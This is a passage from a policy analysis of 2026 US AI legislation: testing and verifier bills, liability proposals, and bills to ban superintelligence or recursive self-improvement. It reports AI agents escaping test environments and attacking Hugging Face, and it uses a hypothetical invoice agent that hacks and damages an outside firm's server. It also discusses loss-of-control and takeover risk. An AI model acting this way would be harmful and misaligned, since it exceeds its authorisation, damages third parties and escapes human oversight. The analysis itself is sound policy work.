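Even so, the verifier's assessment is mainly a review of a company's policies, monitoring and safeguards. Under the bill, each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a license, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. One verifier might test every model extensively, while another might rely more on the company's results. Supporters see this as an advantage. The *Washington Examiner* piece argued for private verifiers because adequate tests do not exist yet and someone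 has to develop the science quickly. Competing verifiers may well do that faster than one agency, but companies could also choose the most lenient verifier.

The bill has some protection against such shopping. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence. But the developer would still pick the verifier, and the threat of losing a license only works if someone else discovers the failure.

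The standard a model must meet is the weakest part of the design. The verifier judges whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The wording is almost the same as in June. If a verifier thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model will contribute to a cyberattack costing $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million. That is small compared with the earnings from a leading model, so the model passes on a literal reading. The definition includes no method for weighing deaths against benefits and no rule on whether a company's profits count as benefits, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

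Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The signers of the September letter asked for such standards.

### How the government could stop a model under the July bill

A verifier that considers a catastrophic risk imminent has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. The power over internal use matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

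Trahan's office describes two stages, a provisional order and a final order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it.

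The company can ask for an expedited hearing inside the department, where the Secretary must justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and after that to the appeals court there. Congress receives a copy of every order. These are substantial protections for developers, as is a clause making this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would prevent an administration from informally bypassing the hearing.

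The legal test is demanding. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include providing weapons help that is not publicly available, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, which has no minimum harm requirement. The attack alone would not have justified an emergency order, because nobody has attributed damage on that scale to it. The Secretary would have needed evidence that far greater harm was close.

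If a company's safeguards were found inadequate but no catastrophe was imminent, the verifier would recommend corrections, and the Secretary could not issue an order based on that finding.

A company that breaks the reporting, audit or verification rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in can seek the penalty. Violating an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over the 90 days of a final order. Willful violations are crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill. A fine of $1 million a day is a modest threat to a company with billions in revenue, but the prospect of prison gives executives a strong reason to obey an order.

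### What Trahan changed in November

Most visibly, the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is also no longer formally on the bill, though Trahan has said that the two are still talking, Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. In July the bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The revision keeps the basic design: a regulator in the Commerce Department, private verifiers, and government power to block a dangerous model. The changes gave Trahan a text that more Democrats can support but lost her the Republican who led the July version.

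### Government evaluators, or a license

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a larger role in testing. It would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The evaluators would apply the government's safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

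Other industries already have resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at US power plants since the late 1970s, and federal examiners work on site at the largest banks. An inspector who is there every day can see how a company behaves between formal reviews, and might have noticed that a supposedly closed test environment was connected to the internet. But the government would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and the companies they would inspect pay far more than it does.

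In their release of 19 November, the sponsors also promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and due process for developers. They describe the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That standard seems close to the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary's separate power to block a release does not require an emergency. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and make developers liable for some harms their models cause to third parties.

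Schiff's MONITOR Act, like Trahan's bill, would use private verifiers, but it would also require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Putting the practice into law would let companies plan for it and would make it much harder for a later president to drop.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
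|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 bill, as Trahan revised it in November | November outline and December discussion draft | Bill that Schiff announced on 3 December |
| Sponsors | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) led the July version | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations; verifiers only for very large developers (July figures) | Frontier models | The most advanced models |
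| Who evaluates | Private verifiers with a federal license | Government evaluators inside the company | Private verifiers |
| When | Continuously, with no approval before release | Before internal use and before release | Before release |
| Standard | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk (July wording); no binding federal safety standards | Safety standards that the government sets | Federal approval |
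| How the government blocks a model | Order from the Secretary of Commerce, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July wording) | The Secretary blocks an unacceptably dangerous release, or issues an emergency order | It withholds approval |

### One model under each bill

Suppose that Congress enacts one of the three bills on 1 July 2027 and that its main provisions are in force by March 2029. A developer with $20 billion in revenue finishes training a model on 1 March 2029, and wants to release it to its engineers on 15 March and to its customers on 1 June. In the second week of March, tests suggest that the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls power grids.

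Under the FRONTIER Act, with the July deadlines, much of the preparation was due long before 15 March. The Under Secretary's rules for verifiers were due by 28 December 2027, and the company's safety framework and first audit were due by 1 July 2028. The company does not need anyone's permission on 15 March. Its framework must explain how it decides on internal use, and its verifier can examine the test results at any time.

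If the verifier concluded on 12 March that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the case by 15 March. A provisional order issued on 16 March would last until 30 April. A final order issued on 30 April would run until 29 July, so the company would miss its June release unless it met the conditions for lifting the order or won its appeal. But the company could argue that a model on its own servers, 11 weeks from release, poses no "present or impending" risk to any power grid. If the verifier agreed, it would recommend better safeguards, and the company could release the model on 1 June once it had published its report on the model.

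Under the SAFE AI Act, the first decision would come before 15 March. Government evaluators would have two weeks to test the model to keep the engineers on schedule, and internal use would have to wait if testing took longer. The discovery about power grids would count against the model in that decision, whether or not anyone thought an attack was close. The company would have to bring the model up to the government's standards, and the evaluators would examine it again before release, which the Secretary could still refuse in May.

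Under the MONITOR Act, the main decision would come just before 1 June. A private verifier would evaluate the model, and the company would wait for approval. Without approval by that date, customers would not get the model.

Delay would therefore have a different effect under each bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, an understaffed regulator would help the company, because a model can be released unless someone acts to stop it. Under the MONITOR Act, the same regulator would delay every release, including those of safe models. The SAFE AI Act falls in between, because the government must finish its tests, but a model that meets the standards can then be released unless the Secretary objects. For companies that release several models a year, the speed of testing may matter more than the wording of the standard.

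### Cantwell's framework and the AI Kill Switch Act

Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 is less detailed than these bills but may influence all of them, since Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate committee responsible for AI. Cantwell wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write clear, measurable and enforceable standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. An independent audit should confirm that a covered model meets them before it is released. The framework combines the SAFE AI Act's government standards with the MONITOR Act's check before every release, and is hard to reconcile with a bill that has no binding federal standards.

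The standards would address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, AI systems that improve themselves, and agents that escape from secure test environments. The last item is a direct response to the summer's incidents. NIST, which would write the standards, mostly produces guidance that companies adopt voluntarily. It has little experience with enforcement, so Congress would probably have to give that job to another office.

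Cantwell also proposes separate standards for open-source models, which anyone can download and run. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce can make a company switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The separate standards fill this gap, because only a check before release can prevent harm from these models.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns shutting down AI systems. The other bills were largely written on the assumption that a developer can shut down its systems when the government orders it. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI let its tests continue despite its own security alerts.

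### The 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. Several generations of models could appear in that time without the tests that the bill requires.

The sponsors have a partial answer, because the Secretary of Commerce would receive the emergency power almost immediately. But the Secretary would need to know about an emergency before issuing an order and, until the evaluators start work, would have to rely on what companies volunteer, on whistleblowers and on CAISI's existing work. The Secretary could hardly have acted, for example, on break-ins that Anthropic itself had not noticed.

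Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to write standards, take public comments and hire evaluators before it can test anything, and rushed standards might not survive a challenge in court. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the power to fine those developers was due a year after that. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets shorter deadlines of 180 days for the main rules and a year for frameworks and audits. It would also require much less of the government, which would license testers instead of employing them as it would under the SAFE AI Act.

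The strongest argument against the delay is that it postpones duties companies could take on immediately. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Applying similar duties nationally would need little preparation, and the reports would give the Secretary a better basis for emergency orders. The sponsors could have those duties take effect within weeks and keep the 18-month delay for the government's own testing. Some outside checking may exist by then anyway, because the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

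If the SAFE AI Act became law after 20 July 2027, its testing provisions would begin under the next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029. Democrats who distrust the Trump administration may find the delay easier to accept for that reason. Until then, though, Trump's Secretary of Commerce would hold the emergency power, which is the part of the bill that depends most on the Secretary's judgment.

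## Bills on when AI companies must pay for harm

A liability bill makes someone pay after an AI model does damage, whereas the testing bills are meant to stop a dangerous model beforehand. Supporters of liability expect it to make developers more careful. It would give companies a direct financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

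Some of Trump's officials also favor liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). But Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law is enough, while Lori Trahan and several senators want to change it.

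An example shows what they disagree about. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to reconcile its supplier invoices. One record is missing, so the agent exploits a security flaw in an outside firm's server to look for it. In doing so, it corrupts the firm's database. The firm spends $1 million on repairs and loses $9 million in sales while its systems are down. Nobody at the retailer or the agent's developer wanted the break-in, and the firm has no contract with either.

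### What the firm would have to prove today

The firm's claim would fall under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on when one party must compensate another for harm. To win a negligence case, the firm must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that a break-in by an AI agent was unforeseeable. A firm suing over the break-in would still have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and the industry has few settled practices against which to judge the developer's conduct.

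The economic loss rule may be a bigger obstacle. Under this rule, courts in most states do not let plaintiffs recover financial losses from a defendant they have no contract with unless there was also injury or property damage. The firm might therefore be unable to recover its $9 million in lost sales. It could argue that the corrupted database is damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

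If a human employee of the retailer had broken in to finish the job, the firm might have sued the retailer, because employers often have to pay for wrongs their staff commit at work. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort that an employer would have to pay for. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks existing law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something that would be criminal for a person.

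Product liability would help the firm less than it first seems. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even to a bystander, and sometimes without having been careless. But the firm would be complaining about the agent's design, and for design defects many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking whether the developer was careful. The economic loss rule also applies to product liability claims.

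It is also unclear whether the agent is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product liability law defines a product as tangible property, with some exceptions. Customers usually pay for access to an AI model over the internet, which looks more like buying a service.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue, but it requires intentional access without authorization. It also rules out civil suits over negligent software design, which is roughly what the firm would allege.

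Section 230 of the Communications Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It should not block the outside firm's complaint about this break-in, because an intrusion isn't publishing. The section matters more for chatbots. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer has a weaker claim to protection than a social media company has for its users' posts. The developer could argue that the answers draw on users' prompts and other people's writing, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. A draft bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would end Section 230, according to PYMNTS.

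### What courts decided in 2025 and 2026

The most important ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided in May 2025. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and a federal judge let his mother's design-defect claim proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses the case as part of a wider move toward applying product law to AI. The ruling came before trial and does not bind other courts. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

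In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for the company partly because it had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. Reasonable care can therefore protect a developer from liability even when its model makes a clear error.

Juries can still award large sums. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software, although it put most of the blame on the driver. The judge upheld the award in February 2026. The case involved a death and a physical car, so neither the economic loss rule nor doubts about whether software is a product blocked the claim.

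Two other rulings involve situations more like the break-in. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines sue the security company CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass over a faulty software update that grounded its flights. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, finding that Amazon would probably win under the federal hacking law. An appeals court soon paused the order. Perplexity meant its agent to enter those accounts, so intent was much easier to show than it would be for the retailer's invoice agent.

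More court rulings are coming. OpenAI faced a dozen suits in August 2026 over deaths, mental distress and what plaintiffs call a dangerous public nuisance, according to Axios. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes another suit, *St. Clair*, over AI-generated fake images.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Some on the left also argue against new legislation. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why lawmakers should panic when they could use existing laws. They considered "mass panic" the worst setting for making policy and suspected that plans by the largest AI companies to slow down together would create a cartel.

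Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that under existing law the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and state courts can extend tort principles to new situations, as they have for centuries (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests they see possible violations of current law.

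The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a center-left think tank, reached a similar conclusion from a more business-friendly position. It argued that fraudulent or unfair uses of AI are already illegal and that state enforcers have the tools they need. It opposed letting private, for-profit lawyers enforce AI laws in place of government prosecutors.

Public enforcement would do little to compensate the outside firm, though. An attorney general may not pursue the case, and a penalty usually goes to the government. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the main power the FTC had used to recover money for victims. The firm would need its own claim to get its $10 million back.

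Courts can develop the law, but only one case at a time, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told senators when Schumer was last majority leader. LawAI said that existing law would work well in some respects but that courts might respond slowly, leave some victims without compensation and penalize the wrong parties. Ohm also thinks existing law is insufficient. At the same hearing, he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm whether or not they had been careless.

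Wimbish and Dayen's argument is strongest for chatbots that injure their users, since at least one court, in *Garcia*, has let such a case proceed. It is much weaker for agents that cause financial loss to strangers. Courts might eventually hold companies liable for those losses too, but Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they saw AI as socially useful.

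### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, Targeted News Service reported. It concerns harm done by AI agents. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. These third parties include outside firms that never agreed to deal with the agent. They could sue for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

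The biggest change is to the standard of fault. Stanciuc reported that under the October draft, developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The outside firm would no longer need to show which precaution the developer had missed, but it would still have to prove that the developer's agent broke in and that the break-in caused the $10 million loss.

Strict liability usually leaves defendants some defenses, and which ones the bill allows could matter as much as the standard. The developer might argue that the firm had neglected a known security flaw, or that the retailer had switched off the agent's safeguards. If Congress added a defense for developers that follow an approved safety standard, the bill would work much more like negligence law. Companies are likely to ask for changes like this when the draft comes back in 2027.

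Trahan may have less influence over this bill than over her testing bill. Bills that create a new right to sue normally go at least partly to the House Judiciary Committee, and she sits on Energy and Commerce. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that party leaders were also annoyed that she had bypassed them in proposing the FRONTIER Act. But the liability draft avoids Democrats' main complaint about the July version of that act, that it would override state laws.

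### The SAFE AI clause and the bipartisan bills

The December 2026 discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would let victims seek compensation. When the sponsors released their outline in November, Sara Jacobs's office emphasized civil penalties, which punish a company but do not compensate its victims.

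The word "unintended" could be ambiguous. The invoice agent's break-in is an easy case because neither the developer nor the retailer intended it. But if a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, the criminal intends the break-in and the developer does not. Unless Congress specifies whose intention counts, courts could disagree about whether the bank may sue the developer.

At the end of September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would base liability on fault. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley said developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, Roll Call reported.

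Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it, so it is harder to prove than negligence. But Stanciuc described the bill as making developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. The outside firm's chances would depend heavily on which wording a court applied.

An earlier bipartisan bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI as a product. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. Companies that deploy an AI system would be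 liable if they substantially modified or misused it, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and able to pay.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A developer could have to pay for harm caused by a model released before the law existed. The bill expires when the 119th Congress ends, and Durbin, its lead Democrat, retires in January 2027, so it will need a new one if it is reintroduced.

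*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that other senators were negotiating a broader bill in September 2026 that would give AI companies a duty of care. That duty would help the outside firm with the first step of a negligence case, but the firm would still have to prove carelessness unless the bill also dealt with the other steps.

### Who would win the $10 million

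In this example, the developer had tested the invoice agent in line with industry practice and had seen no sign that it would break into other companies' systems. The entries below describe the named version of each bill, on the assumption that the bill covers this developer.

| Rule | What decides the case | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer followed industry practice, and most of the loss is purely financial | Developer |
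| Product liability | The agent may not be a product, and the economic loss rule still applies | Developer |
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025 bill) | The agent is a product, but the firm must show that it was defective | Firm, if a safer design was feasible |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (as announced in September 2026) | The developer did not know of the risk and disregard it | Developer |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026 draft) | Reasonable care is no defense | Firm |
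| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | The action was unintended and harmed a third party | Firm |

The result under the AI LEAD Act depends on how the developer could have built the agent. The firm's engineers might show that the developer could have limited the agent to the retailer's own systems without making it much less useful. The developer would have a better defense if the agent needed wide internet access to do its work.

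Now suppose the developer's security system had flagged similar behavior twice and managers had let the agent keep running, much as OpenAI did in its tests before the attack on Hugging Face. The harmed firm would have a strong case under the AI Agent Accountability Act because the managers knew about the risk. Its negligence claim would also be much stronger, though the economic loss rule could still limit the award to the cost of repairs. Under the CLAIM Act, the alerts would not affect whether the developer had to pay.

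The firm could also sue the retailer, but the retailer would probably avoid liability under any of these rules because it did nothing unusual. That would change if it had given the agent hacking tools or removed the agent's safeguards.

### Would the threat of paying prevent harm?

The best argument for strict liability is that developers know far more about their models than regulators, judges or victims do. Under negligence law, a developer has to take the precautions a court would consider reasonable, and the court only hears about precautions the victim's lawyers can identify. Under strict liability, no regulator has to foresee the particular failure. The developer pays for every break-in, so it has a reason to look for better safeguards itself, and to not release an agent whose expected damage exceeds its earnings, however carefully it built the agent.

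This incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If the developer has $5 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year, or 1 percent of the expected harm. The company has little financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year on prevention. A catastrophe that killed a large part of the population might also leave no court able to award damages.

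The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability because a failure of frontier AI could cause losses that no victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. The institute's model state law, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category that courts have long applied to work such as blasting. But most developers couldn't absorb a loss too large for any insurer. The largest technology companies could pay more than a start-up, though still not the whole loss.

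Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem. Owners of US nuclear power plants must carry about $500 million of private insurance per site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. Above that amount, the owners' liability ends and Congress decides what to do. AI would be harder to insure because insurers have little loss history for setting prices. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business policies.

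Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for near misses. If an agent caused $10 million of damage in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken, so the company would pay while it still existed. But a jury would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that never happened, and two juries' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100.

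In April 2026, by contrast, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for "critical harms", which include 100 or more deaths or serious injuries and at least $1 billion in property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would qualify only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill would have encouraged disclosure but also reduced developers' already too weak financial incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

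For smaller harms, the main difficulty is proof. Victims may not realize that an AI system was involved, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, noted in *Liability Rules and Standards*. Hugging Face could say only that it suspected an AI agent had attacked it, until OpenAI came forward five days later. A smaller firm with poor records might never find out whose agent had attacked it, and strict liability would not help it sue an unknown developer.

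Once the victim knows whom to sue, the model's inner workings may matter less. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that without studying the car's software. The outside firm could make a similar argument about an invoice agent found inside its server. Congress could also make it easier to get evidence. A European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. In especially complex cases, courts can presume that a product was defective. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a European firm in the outside firm's position could not use it.

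The effect on small developers is the hardest to predict. A $10 million judgment would barely affect OpenAI but could close a start-up, and MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* notes the concern that overly broad liability laws could have a chilling effect. It is also unclear who should pay when a company's product is built on an open-source model. The SAFE AI Act limits the burden on small developers by applying only to frontier models, but people harmed by a smaller developer's agent would have to rely on existing law.

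Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, although demand had also collapsed. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. Congress could similarly limit small AI developers' liability, for example by capping damages, but victims would then bear any losses above the cap.

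## Proposals to ban superintelligence or limit self-improving AI

The testing and liability bills would let companies keep building more capable models, under supervision or at their own financial risk. A smaller group of lawmakers wants to stop some of this work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans across nearly all intellectual work. They and several colleagues would also halt or slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build more capable AI systems, with less and less human work.

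### The case for stopping

Tests before release and compensation after an accident both depend on people still being able to correct a mistake. A system better than its overseers at hacking, persuasion and planning might prevent them from doing so, and nobody has shown how to make such a system reliably do what its developers want. Casar drew that conclusion at a conference in September, saying, "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control," as Janssen (2026) reported in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*.

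Some people in the industry accept much of this reasoning. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes both statements, along with a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. These are expert judgments, not measurements, but the first two conflict with the companies' commercial interests.

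The reason for using a law is competition, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in a 3 September release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in October, but only after the attack on Hugging Face, and the company decides when the pause ends.

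Self-improvement makes the argument stronger. If AI systems write the code, choose the experiments and grade the results, fewer people are in a position to notice that a model has a dangerous flaw or is passing it on to its successor.

A ban would also have drawbacks. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower families' costs. If a two-year pause delayed treatments that would save a million lives a year, two million more people would die, or one in 4,000 of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 4,000. Many supporters of a ban think the danger is hundreds of times greater than that,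 but it is harder for them to show that a US law would reduce it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main new evidence of urgency came two days after the election, from METR, one of the groups that had investigated OpenAI's breach. METR had spent several months working with Anthropic to estimate how much AI was contributing to the company's research, using internal metrics and interviews with employees (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026).

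METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear goals and easily checked results, so the estimate is weaker evidence of progress in skills like choosing which research question to pursue.

METR thought that most of the acceleration now came from AI's role in research. If models used to improve by one unit a month and now improve by two, AI would account for more than half of the extra unit. Much of the total progress would still come from Anthropic's researchers and its growing supply of computing power.

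Full recursive self-improvement, in which a model trains a better successor on its own, has not happened. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the core of model training. But Anthropic employees described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. METR also mentioned redacted evidence that growth might be accelerating continuously, perhaps hyperbolically. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first took six months and each later one took half as long as the last, any number of doublings would fit into one year. In practice, a shortage of chips or some other limit would stop such growth, but Congress might have only months to react.

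Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of showing others how to go faster. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. The interviews alone would be weak evidence, because in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 percent faster. Internal metrics should guard against this error, though readers can't tell how much of the estimate depends on them. A House or Senate committee could ask for the unredacted report in January and subpoena it if Anthropic refused.

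### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the 119th Congress.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban any AI system that meets either part of its definition of superintelligence. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first part covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covered AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

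By the time the bill was unveiled, the first part covered only systems that exceed human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Covering systems that "match" human ability would have banned human-level AI as well.

The bill also bans systems much closer to current technology, covering any with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these traits. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*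 (2026).

If a system had even one such trait, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside a company. The ban on possession could apply to a hobbyist who has downloaded an open-source model, and the ban on funding could apply to an investor.

The bill would separately pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor frontier models throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department.

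Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. Reason reported that the criminal penalties also cover recklessness, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The summary also lists export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic ban would take effect without first requiring any of these.

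The design gives a lot of power to a president who opposes it. Presidents nominate the heads of cabinet departments, so Trump could end the pause early by choosing someone who quickly wrote weak rules. He could also leave the post empty, in which case the pause would continue and no department could approve even a safe model.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Others who worry about the same danger did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he preferred "a more measured approach".

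### Casar's "skinny bill" and Khanna's temporary ban

On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed that the new Congress take up a "skinny bill" on this subject alone. Under it, self-improvement could not go on "unabated" until the situation was under better control. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September act.

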